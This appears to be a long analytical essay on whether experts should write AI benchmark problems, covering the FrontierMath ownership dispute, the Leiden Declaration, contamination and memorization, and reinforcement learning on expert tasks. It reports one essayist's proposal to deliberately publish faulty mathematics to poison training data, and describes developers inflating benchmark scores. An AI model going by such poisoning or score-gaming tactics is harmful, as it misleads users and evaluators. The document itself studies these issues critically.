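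Other researchers have mostly built on *Safetywashing*. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own, much like the result for sycophancy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for known risks. It also points out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

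*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) accepts that safety scores often track capability and proposes instead comparing how well people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without the model. If people do five times as well with the model, the uplift is 5. Such trials can take months, so the proposal includes predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, which means this alternative would still need benchmarks.

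### A boycott in defense of mathematics

*The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay from August 2026, makes the professional case for refusing. Its author is a doctoral student in mathematics at Caltech whose earlier essay, *Mathematicians need to act*, responded to the news that OpenAI's Astra model had settled a famous question in group theory. Most of the later essay is about mathematicians who use AI to prove theorems, and the student wants them to stop. On benchmarks, the student writes that mathematicians who help to test models "feed AI hype", and adds in a footnote that this is so even if they only give a sober account of what the models can't do.

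The essay's first argument is that people understand mathematics best when they do it themselves, and that many would leave a field in which their job was to read proofs by machines. The student compares mathematics in that future to a dead language, which scholars can study but nobody speaks well. The second argument is that companies trained their models on papers and textbooks that mathematicians wrote for everyone, and those models now threaten the mathematicians' jobs. The third is that helping these companies is wrong because they are trying to build AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, which the student thinks would be a disaster if they succeeded. The student also wants a global pause in AI development.

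These arguments don't apply equally to someone who writes benchmark problems. A question with a known answer doesn't deprive anyone of a discovery, so the argument about understanding applies only if the question helps improve models. The complaint about labor is partly about unpaid use, but many benchmark makers pay at least some of their contributors. The ethical argument applies directly because, under it, any help is complicity. On this point the student's view is closest to that of Leahy, who now works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

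The student's remedies go well beyond turning down invitations, and include a boycott by the whole field, keeping new mathematics out of training data and demanding payment from the companies. The student also suggests deliberately publishing faulty mathematics to spoil the models. This would mislead human readers too, which seems inconsistent with an essay about protecting human understanding.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

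Many more mathematicians have backed a milder position. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on June 2, came from a working group of 16 people after a conference in the Netherlands. By late November it had 4,445 signatories. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, as have the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and the institute for computer-aided reasoning that Avigad directs at Carnegie Mellon University.

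The working group shares several of the student's worries. It objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure how well their products reason in general. It also fears that researchers will choose questions because AI can handle them, rather than because they matter. It says mathematicians should enter only partnerships that respect the declaration's values, and should withdraw from harmful work if necessary, but it doesn't ask anyone to boycott AI companies. It also says mathematical societies should insist that nobody trains a model on an author's material without consent. Companies, it says, must let employees and outside contributors speak openly about company policies, which bears on the complaints of FrontierMath contributors.

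A contributor could follow the declaration and still write benchmark problems. Following it would mean asking beforehand whether a developer may train on the problems and whether the contract restricts what the contributor can say. In the earlier essay, the student called the declaration's statements "intelligent and unobjectionable" but said the declaration doesn't go far enough. Avigad's institute describes the recommendations as intentionally modest. So the 4,445 signatures show wide concern about how companies use mathematics, but they don't show support for a boycott.

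### If someone else writes the problem

One person's refusal may change very little. Humanity's Last Exam had about 6,000 candidate questions for 2,500 places, so if one contributor had dropped out, it could have used somebody else's question. Leaving aside the private sets, it would have run short only if 58 percent of those questions had disappeared, and even then the organizers could have offered bigger prizes. Refusal matters more where few people can do the work. Bloom, who knows the Erdős problems well enough to pick 68 worth solving, would be harder to replace.

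A collective boycott could in principle answer this objection, because a large enough one would leave nobody to take over. But early refusals achieve almost nothing until willing experts run short. Until then, each person who refuses gives up money, co-authorship or influence while others get them. The student acknowledges that people who cooperate lose out to those who don't.

Developers also have other sources of problems. The Leiden working group points out that a computer can check formal proofs without human help, so companies can generate an effectively unlimited supply of mathematical problems for training. A boycott wouldn't reduce that supply. It would do more damage to tests that depend on an expert's judgment of what is hard or important.

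The student sees the profession's leverage elsewhere, arguing in the earlier essay that AI companies need mathematicians to check proofs, certify write-ups and lend the products prestige. The need for checking is shrinking as models write more proofs in Lean, and a company can hire its own mathematicians. Prestige is harder to replace, because an AI result impresses the public more if independent mathematicians call it important. They can withhold that praise even if they can't slow the research.

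The student concedes that a worldwide ban on using AI in mathematics is unlikely to succeed, that people could lie about using it, and that countries might not all follow the same rules. The student says the aim is to make a radical position easier to discuss, and that how hard an action is has no bearing on whether it is right. Someone who believes this can refuse to write benchmark problems without expecting to slow AI down. But individual refusal is a weak way to slow AI, and a boycott would need far more support than the essay gives reason to expect.

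### Who would check the companies' claims

Neither Steiner nor the student deals fully with one drawback of refusing. Held-out sets need problems written by people with the right expertise, and without them the public would depend more on the companies' own tests and press releases. The Leiden working group asks mathematicians to assess AI results publicly, especially in their own subfields, and tells governments to consult mathematicians instead of relying on company announcements.

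A partial boycott could make AI testing worse than no boycott would. The experts most suspicious of AI companies would probably leave first, and those who like the companies or need the money would do the testing.

Experts can do some checking without supplying new problems. FutureHouse found doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam by examining questions that were already public, and a mathematician can read a published proof and say whether it matters. But such checking can't show whether a model has memorized the public questions.

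The loss would be smaller if the outside checks are not really independent. An adviser to ControlAI argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* that evaluation organizations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute lack that independence. These organizations rely on AI companies for access to models, and many of their staff used to work at those companies. The adviser reports hearing from insiders that they couldn't publicly criticize a company without losing access, and knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed.

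The adviser's deeper objection is that outside testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. The adviser thinks companies should have to show that their research won't kill everyone before they continue. Under outside testing, development goes on unless somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

Critics who replied to the essay pointed out that some rules exist, such as the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which requires outside evaluations for the most serious risks. Several also argued that a legislature can pass a strict law more easily if organizations that can do the testing already exist. That seems right, but it defends the evaluators as preparation for stronger laws and doesn't show that they have restrained a company so far.

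The complaint about independence applies less to a professor who writes a few questions in the evenings, because he or she has a university salary and doesn't need a company's permission to test a model that anyone can use. But the complaint still applies if the company pays for the problems or holds the answer key.

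## The case that ownership and access decide, and the FrontierMath dispute

Some people think the same expert-written problem can be harmless or harmful, depending on who owns it, who can run models on it and what its author knew when writing it.

Suppose a mathematician writes a hard number theory problem whose answer is a single large integer. If an independent tester keeps the problem and its solution, runs each new model on the problem once, and publishes the score, the model's developer learns little more than the public does. If the developer owns the problem and has the solution, it can train a model on the problem, or run every trial version of its next model on it and keep whichever does best. The mathematician has done the same work in both cases, so someone could accept Christiano's case for measurement when the tester holds the problem and Steiner's case against it when the developer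 does.

FrontierMath became the main test of this view because many of its contributors thought an independent organization would keep their problems, but OpenAI owned them.

### How OpenAI came to own the problems

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote problems, for roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 in fees, a small sum for a leading AI developer.

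The mathematicians signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. They were not to email the problems to anyone or put them into Overleaf or Colab, online services for writing papers and running code. These precautions against contamination were sensible, and they probably strengthened the impression that nobody outside Epoch would have the answers.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which had scored 25.2 percent on the benchmark; no earlier model had scored above 2 percent. The same day, Epoch posted the fifth version of its paper with a new footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could see them.

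In January 2025 an Epoch contractor, who goes by Meemi on the forum LessWrong, publicly objected. According to AI News, Meemi wrote that Epoch should have disclosed the funding, and that contractors deciding whether to work on a benchmark should know their work might help improve AI. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. By January 21 Fortune was describing "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

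Epoch apologized and set out the terms within days. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the statements.

That set of 50 did not exist yet when OpenAI announced o3's score, so nobody else could check the score on problems OpenAI had never seen. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch first wrote about the held-out set as if it were already in place, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, corrected this, as the forum user bruce noted in a summary. Glazer believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it.

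It matters who runs the test. For a smaller model, o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32 percent and Epoch found 11 percent. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* found the gap exhausting. In the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gives three innocent explanations for such differences. OpenAI may have given its models better tools or more computing time, or the scores may differ because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch used 290.

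### Two accounts of the contract

In his first explanation, Besiroglu put much of the blame on the contract. He wrote in reply to Meemi that it had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder's identity or OpenAI's access to most of the data. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI described the contract differently in its later statement. Epoch said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and that it had asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. But the agreement, it said, had not barred it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

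The two accounts are mostly compatible. A contract can forbid naming a customer but still allow saying that it is an AI company. Besiroglu had also written that Epoch told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, without saying which one, which the contract presumably allowed. The accounts differ on who was responsible. Besiroglu blamed OpenAI's terms for keeping the contributors uninformed, while Epoch later admitted that it could have told all of them an AI company was paying and did not do so systematically. That was the fact they most needed, because a mathematician who heard it would have known to ask what the company was getting.

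The statement doesn't settle whether Epoch could have told contributors privately that the sponsor would hold their solutions. Besiroglu had said the contract kept this secret, among other things. OpenAI had given its permission by December 20, so the contract can't explain why contributors still heard nothing from Epoch in the weeks that followed, as bruce alleged.

This could have been confusion rather than strategy. One commenter guessed that the people recruiting mathematicians had not been in the meetings with OpenAI, or were not thinking about how the agreement would look to a contributor. Most outsiders could not tell which it was from the public record, but the contributors lost the same choice either way.

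The mathematicians may have lost money too. Epoch is a nonprofit that at the time got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI*. Another commenter pointed out that people often accept less from a nonprofit than from a company, so some mathematicians may have unknowingly given OpenAI a discount they meant for a nonprofit.

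### What a promise not to train leaves out

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Several people told him to get the agreement in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to check it and developers often don't notice what they are training on. A written promise would still have been better, because OpenAI would have faced more legal risk if a whistleblower showed it had broken the promise.

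Critics' more basic objection was that OpenAI could keep the promise and still use FrontierMath as a development metric. Suppose a team tests ten trial versions of a model, makes ten variations on the best one and tests those. After five rounds, it has run the benchmark 50 times and used the scores to choose what to build.

The team can do this only if it holds the answer key. If Epoch had kept the only copy, OpenAI would have had to send it each version for marking, and Epoch could have agreed to mark only finished models. One critic argued that testing the final model shows how far the developer got, while testing many small models and unfinished versions helps it get further. A developer could also use worked solutions to check whether its automatic grader recognizes sound reasoning.

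Nat McAleese of OpenAI answered this wider charge, at least for o1 and o3, saying that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide their development at all. McAleese said the company had downloaded the problems long after finalizing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after picking the version to announce.

This is believable because only a few months passed between the start of work on the benchmark and the o3 announcement. FrontierMath would also have been a poor development metric in 2024, because a model that scores 2 percent on 180 problems has solved only three or four, too few to tell a better design from a lucky one. But McAleese's assurance covered only o1 and o3. The score becomes a much more useful guide once models solve a quarter or half of the problems, as they have since, and OpenAI still has most of the answers.

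Epoch's held-out problems can't settle the dispute, though they work well enough as a check on memorization. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of those whose solutions it lacks. On Tier 4, a later and harder set, it solved 25 percent of the first kind and 55 percent of the second. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

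This is weak reassurance for the main problems because Epoch withholds only 53 solutions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in favor of the held-out problems to 25 points in favor of the ones OpenAI has. The Tier 4 result is better evidence, and it matches an earlier result in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, where GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI has and 10 of the 20 it has never seen. Those 20 may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the other 28. Running another company's models on both groups would show whether they are easier.

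This evidence concerns whether OpenAI's models memorized answers. If OpenAI instead used the score to choose better designs, the resulting model really would be better at mathematics. Its scores would rise on the held-out problems as well as the others, so comparing the two would not reveal how OpenAI had used the benchmark. A held-out set can therefore protect the public from an inflated score, but it doesn't prevent a contributor's problems from helping to accelerate AI.

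### Those who defended the benchmark

One commenter who explained how OpenAI could use frequent testing said FrontierMath still seemed good on balance, because the benefit of informing the world probably outweighed the harm of speeding up AI. The commenter cared less about when powerful AI arrives than about how abruptly it arrives, and was unsure how FrontierMath would affect that. A critic agreed that abruptness matters more but still thought the benchmark was not worth the lost time, especially if the organization publishing the scores avoids talking about the risks.

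Others doubted that there was much acceleration. One asked why OpenAI would need these few hundred problems when it already had a vast supply of hard ones to train on. The reply was that excellent, very hard benchmarks are scarce even though training material is plentiful. The same skeptic noted that if OpenAI had faked o3's score, that would slow progress rather than speed it up. This is a fair point about the research, though an inflated score could still attract investment. People in the dispute often treated cheating and acceleration as the same complaint.

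Mathematicians had a parallel argument on a discussion board for users of Lean, the proof language. In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), Jason Rute, an AI researcher who acknowledged conflicts of interest, thought critics were being far too hard on Epoch. He argued that everyone had for years loosely trusted OpenAI and Google not to train directly on public tests such as competition problems, and he saw no reason to assume cheating now just because OpenAI had early access. He expected o3's result to hold up more or less, and believed that Epoch was sincerely trying to put things right. His argument is a good answer to the accusation of cheating, but it doesn't address the concerns of a contributor who would have said no to OpenAI.

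The mathematician Kevin Buzzard felt tricked about the difficulty of the problems rather than about access. He had told the magazine *Science* that if AI could get anywhere on this dataset, it was "game over for mathematicians". Then OpenAI announced a score of 25 percent, and it emerged that about a quarter of the problems were at the level of undergraduate courses or the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Buzzard came to see the affair as a publicity stunt. Experts who only provide a quote about a benchmark also need to know what is in it and who will use it in advertising.

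Joseph Myers, who helps build Lean's mathematical library, attributed the anger to a clash of habits. Mathematicians routinely acknowledge their funders in print, and anyone can look up their public grants. AI companies have trained on material without permission before, so people reasonably suspect that a company with access to data may train on it. Myers preferred the approach of the AIMO competition, where models work without internet access. The organizers use each problem only once and never give it to the models' builders. That would satisfy nearly everyone who thinks access decides the matter, but the organizers have to find new problems every time.

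### Who holds the later problems

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make the same facts public. It has mostly become more open since then, without excluding AI companies.

OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and Epoch withholds 20 of them from OpenAI entirely. This is stricter than the arrangement for the main set (Tiers 1–3). OpenAI has the statements of all 300 problems in that set and could in principle pay a mathematician to work out the solutions it lacks. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment, said it had signed no confidentiality agreement, and published a Tier 4 score of 2 percent.

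Epoch changed the ownership for Open Problems, the collection of unsolved problems. Epoch is the sole owner, and a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the work. Anyone can read the problems. Epoch sells access to the verifiers and has committed to offer it on uniform terms and never exclusively. A buyer must tell both Epoch and the contributor when a verifier accepts a solution, and the three share the right to publish it. Contributors remain free to work on their own problems.

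According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was the only buyer of the verifiers as of July 2026. The verifiers let OpenAI check its models' attempts automatically. A developer needs the same kind of check to train a model with verifiable rewards, and Epoch mentions no ban on using the verifiers for training. A mathematician who objected to secrecy or special treatment has more reason to contribute here than to Tier 4, but one who objects to helping OpenAI does not.

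Epoch AI has published both the problems in the Erdős benchmark and the code for running them, so no company can get privileged access and Epoch can't refuse access to anyone.

The table shows who holds what. The numbers for Tiers 1–4 are from before a correction in June 2026.

| Problem set | Funding and ownership | What OpenAI has | What other developers have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | OpenAI commissioned and owns it | All 290 private problems, with solutions to 237 | 10 public problems |
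| Tier 4 | OpenAI commissioned it | 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions | 2 public problems |
| Open Problems | Epoch owns it, with a Schmidt Sciences grant | The problems, and verifiers it bought | The problems, and the option to buy verifiers |
| Erdős | Public | Everything | Everything |

The June correction showed that private ownership also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch found errors in 42 percent of the problems in Tiers 1–4, fixed 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Outsiders such as FutureHouse had found the faults in Humanity's Last Exam within months because they could download it. Epoch can't share OpenAI's problems without OpenAI's written permission, so other researchers couldn't check them the same way. The extent of the errors became public only about a year and a half after the launch, when Epoch ran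 its own AI-assisted review.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected set, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was leading when Epoch released the new version.

### What a contributor needs to know

Some contributors had probably assumed that Epoch shared their worries about AI. In the discussion of Meemi's post, one critic said that people who wrote questions likely thought they were helping to build warning signs. But in *Our funding*, Epoch AI describes its staff as split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and itself as neutral. It chooses projects to improve public understanding and accepts that many of them may also advance AI. That position isn't dishonest, but contributors need to know about it to make an informed choice.

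Informed consent in this setting means being able to predict, before handing over a problem, who could use it and for what. After FrontierMath, a careful contributor would want answers to these questions:

1. Who is paying? If the benchmark's maker can't name the funder, is it an AI developer, and when will the maker be free to name it?

2. Who will own the problem, and may its author still publish it or use it in research? The maker's good intentions count for little if the owner can overrule them.

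3. Who will see the statement, the final answer and the worked solution? A company may get one without the others, and access can differ between parts of the same benchmark.

4. May anyone train a model on the problem? May anyone use it to compare unfinished versions of a model? Both answers should be in writing, with a consequence for breaking them.

5. Does a held-out set exist yet, and will someone independent run it before the funder advertises a score?

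6. Can the funder block or delay an embarrassing result? On this point Epoch had negotiated well, because its agreement with OpenAI left it free to test any company's models and publish the scores.

7. Will the maker tell contributors if the terms change, and can they withdraw? An independent tester can delete a problem when its author asks. Once a developer has downloaded it, the author has no practical way to get it back.

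## Whether expert problems make good training material

A developer that has a problem and its answer key can train a model on them unless a contract forbids it. How much the model improves depends largely on how often it already solves such problems and on what its earlier training data included about the subject.

### One round of reinforcement learning

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a developer uses it on a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness so that they differ. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training software then adjusts the model to make the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to read the solutions or show the model how to solve the problem.

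The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other seven. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for a common version of the method. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

advantage of attempt *i* = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the average reward of the eight attempts and *σ* is their standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success counts for more.

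If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if all eight succeed, because every reward and the average are then 1. The table shows how often eight attempts include at least one success and one failure.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts are mixed |
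|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A problem is most useful for training when the model solves it some of the time. The leading models of 2024 failed nearly all the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), so they would probably have learned little from attempting most of them. Today's best models answer most of HLE-Diamond correctly, and they presumably solve many of its questions on some attempts but not others. A very hard benchmark may therefore be better training material two years after its release than when it first comes out.

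Developers can also use a problem that their model never solves if they have a worked solution. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. They briefly trained the model to imitate worked solutions to these problems, then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions came from a teacher model, but an expert's explanation could presumably also work. That would make the explanations HLE's organizers asked for, and the FrontierMath solutions OpenAI holds, more valuable for training than the final answers alone.

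### A thousand problems, or one

Three experiments from 2025 suggest that a few hundred problems can be plenty for training. During the FrontierMath dispute, a skeptic had asked why OpenAI would need a few hundred more.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on 59,000 questions, then chose 1,000 of them for quality, difficulty and variety. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) narrowed tens of millions of problems down to 817 and collected good solutions from people and AI models. Both papers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, to imitate the solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on a much smaller Qwen model, which made 1,024 attempts at the same geometry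 problem at each training step.

| Study | Training problems | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | AIME 2024, a school contest with 30 problems | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | MATH-500, a set of 500 contest problems | 36.0% | 73.6% |

The AIME scores are rough. In the first two rows, both teams started with the same untrained model and gave it the same test, but their scores for it differ by ten points, partly because one team ran the test once and the other averaged 16 runs. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

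The choice of problems seems to matter. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 questions picked at random, it scored 36.7 percent, four problems fewer than with the selected set. With all 59,000 questions, it scored 53.3 percent, one problem more than with the selected set. Ye and colleagues compared training on 500 easy problems with training on 500 from past AIME contests. The harder problems led to a score about 16 points higher on AIME 2024, although past AIME problems also resemble the test more closely. For reinforcement learning, *LIMR* (2025) similarly reports that 1,389 selected problems matched or beat the full set of 8,523.

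But the model must already know the subject. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on their 817 problems, it scored only 10.0 percent. That model had originally been trained on less mathematics. In the *s1* experiment, a grader judged just 53.6 percent of the 1,000 Gemini solutions correct, so the model can't have improved mainly by learning right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model could already reason and that the training "just activates" this ability.

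The single-problem result is less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues got a similar gain from a question about wind pressure on a sail, even though its answer key was 12.8 and the right answer is closer to 12.7. When they changed the key to 4, which is plainly wrong, the model still rose from 36.0 to 57.0 percent on MATH-500. When they rewarded only varied output and not correctness, it reached 63.4 percent, a gain of around 27 points without any answer key. Some of the improvement came from the model learning to put its answers in the expected format. Meta's Llama 3.2 gained only five points from the sail question and 2.4 from a full set of 1,209 problems.

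An expert's problem can't deserve much credit for a gain that a developer could get without it.

### Learning and remembering

Qwen's large gains may also be partly due to the choice of test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models 60 percent of the text of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model of similar size did so for 3.8 percent, so Qwen had very probably seen much of the test during training. Wang and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family and relied heavily on the same test.

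In another experiment covered by the review, researchers gave the same Qwen model random rewards during training, regardless of whether its answers were right, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. On another benchmark without contamination, only rewarding correct answers gave stable gains.

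Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that they make the model retrieve stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to versions of models from different stages of their initial training. Early versions barely improved under any reward, while some later ones reached high accuracy with random rewards. This suggests that random rewards can also bring out a real skill that a model has but rarely uses. *Checking the Checkers* adds a third possibility, that a quirk of the training algorithm favors habits the model already has, but considers the question open. If any of these explanations is right, a test older than the model is a poor measure of what the training problems taught it.

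To see why a memorized answer is not a capability gain, suppose a model can really solve 40 of a benchmark's 100 problems and has memorized the answers to 20 of the other 60. It scores 60 percent. On 100 new problems of the same difficulty, it scores 40. In general, if *a* is the model's true accuracy and *m* is the share of the remaining problems whose answers it has memorized,

score = *a* + *m*(1 − *a*).

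The extra points in the second term don't help anyone with a new problem, so a developer that trains this way can advertise a higher score but doesn't have a better model.

Questions of fact are a partial exception, because the answer is all there is to learn from them. A model that has memorized how many tendons the hummingbird's bone supports has learned a fact about hummingbirds, but it is no better at anatomy in general.

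### New ability or old ability drawn out

A genuine gain may be a new ability or more reliable use of an existing one. Researchers distinguish the two by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models scored higher at pass@1, but that the base models they were trained from caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. It concluded that the training had not produced fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

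Yang (2026) reexamined this evidence in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Only one of nine public models showed a statistically reliable reversal, and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing nine models. Yang then tested four models on 1,060 problems absent from one of the main training sets, with room for long answers. The two smaller models fell behind their base models after many attempts, but the two larger ones did not. The reversals came from 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base model could solve, on which training had locked the model into a wrong answer. On average, training made hard problems easier for the models to solve.

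Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the cleanest experiment, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models first learned from problems with two to ten steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which they could solve only occasionally, the models could solve problems they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. On the familiar problems, training made the models more reliable but didn't extend what they could do. This fits the earlier calculation with eight attempts, in which the useful problems are those a model sometimes solves.

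Models may have more to learn from training on tool use. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with a search tool on 200 questions. Some test questions required the model to use the result of one search to choose the next. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved 73. The gain over the base model is too small to be convincing, since reinforcement learning added five solved questions and lost one. The advantage over imitation is firmer, with nine questions solved only by the model trained by reinforcement learning and one solved only by the imitation model. Neither the gain nor the loss carried over to mathematics, where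 the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 84 of 100 problems, the same as before training.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by changing a small share of its word choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small Qwen model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent after reinforcement learning. They had the original model write each solution and used the trained model's choice only where the two preferred different next words or word fragments, about 4 percent of the time. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

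*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward alone mostly brings out what a model can already do, and that creating an ability takes new information, tools or a wider search. By that standard, an expert who supplies a worked solution contributes more than one who supplies only a numerical answer.

Training that only draws out an existing ability can still concern someone worried about acceleration. By Yang's calculation, a model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But a user who doesn't know the answer often can't tell which attempt is right. If training raises the success rate from 1 percent to 80 percent, the model becomes far more useful, even though it could in some sense already solve the problem.

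### Experts' tasks and stronger models

Most of these experiments used small models, which were still easy to improve. Two experiments from autumn 2026 are better evidence about current models.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, improved by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks after reinforcement learning solely on 1,700 coding tasks built by experts. In 700 of these tasks, the model worked at a computer's command line to produce a finished piece of work, which hidden programs written by experts then checked. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, a test of builds that take hours, where the model went from completing one of 20 tasks to completing five.

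*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training Nvidia's model on five sets of tasks from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data. The software engineering set raised the model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9 to 92.1 percent. A set of questions about PDF documents unexpectedly added eight points on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. The tool-use set taught the model to check its messages more often. Before training, it opened neither the inbox nor the messaging app Slack in 74 percent of AutomationBench tasks, so it often acted without the information it needed. After training, this fell to 41 percent.

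Habits like looking before acting can help with many kinds of tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found something similar when a model trained on about 800 environments for debugging and system administration also got better at data and numerical work. The *Leiden Declaration* notes that companies train on mathematics partly because they assume that skill at proving theorems will extend to general reasoning. These experiments support a narrower version of that assumption, for computer tasks that share working habits.

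So a few thousand problems can be enough to matter. HLE or FrontierMath would provide a reasonable number for a training run, though questions with short answers may be less useful for training than tasks with a working environment and a program that checks the result. At least one benchmark with such tasks, in cybersecurity, includes training rewards.

### What a volunteer's problem competes with

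That conclusion is about whole collections, which developers can buy. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits professionals to write and grade data for AI companies. In the first half of 2026 it took in $614 million, 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models, and paid about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese-language profile, took these figures from fundraising documents that the news site The Information had obtained. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the previous year's.

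In six months, one supplier paid its contractors about $410 million (two thirds of $614 million), roughly 3,400 times what GPQA cost to make. Some of that money paid for grading conversations and testing models rather than writing problems with checkable answers, but the difference in scale is still very large. Surge and Scale AI sell similar work.

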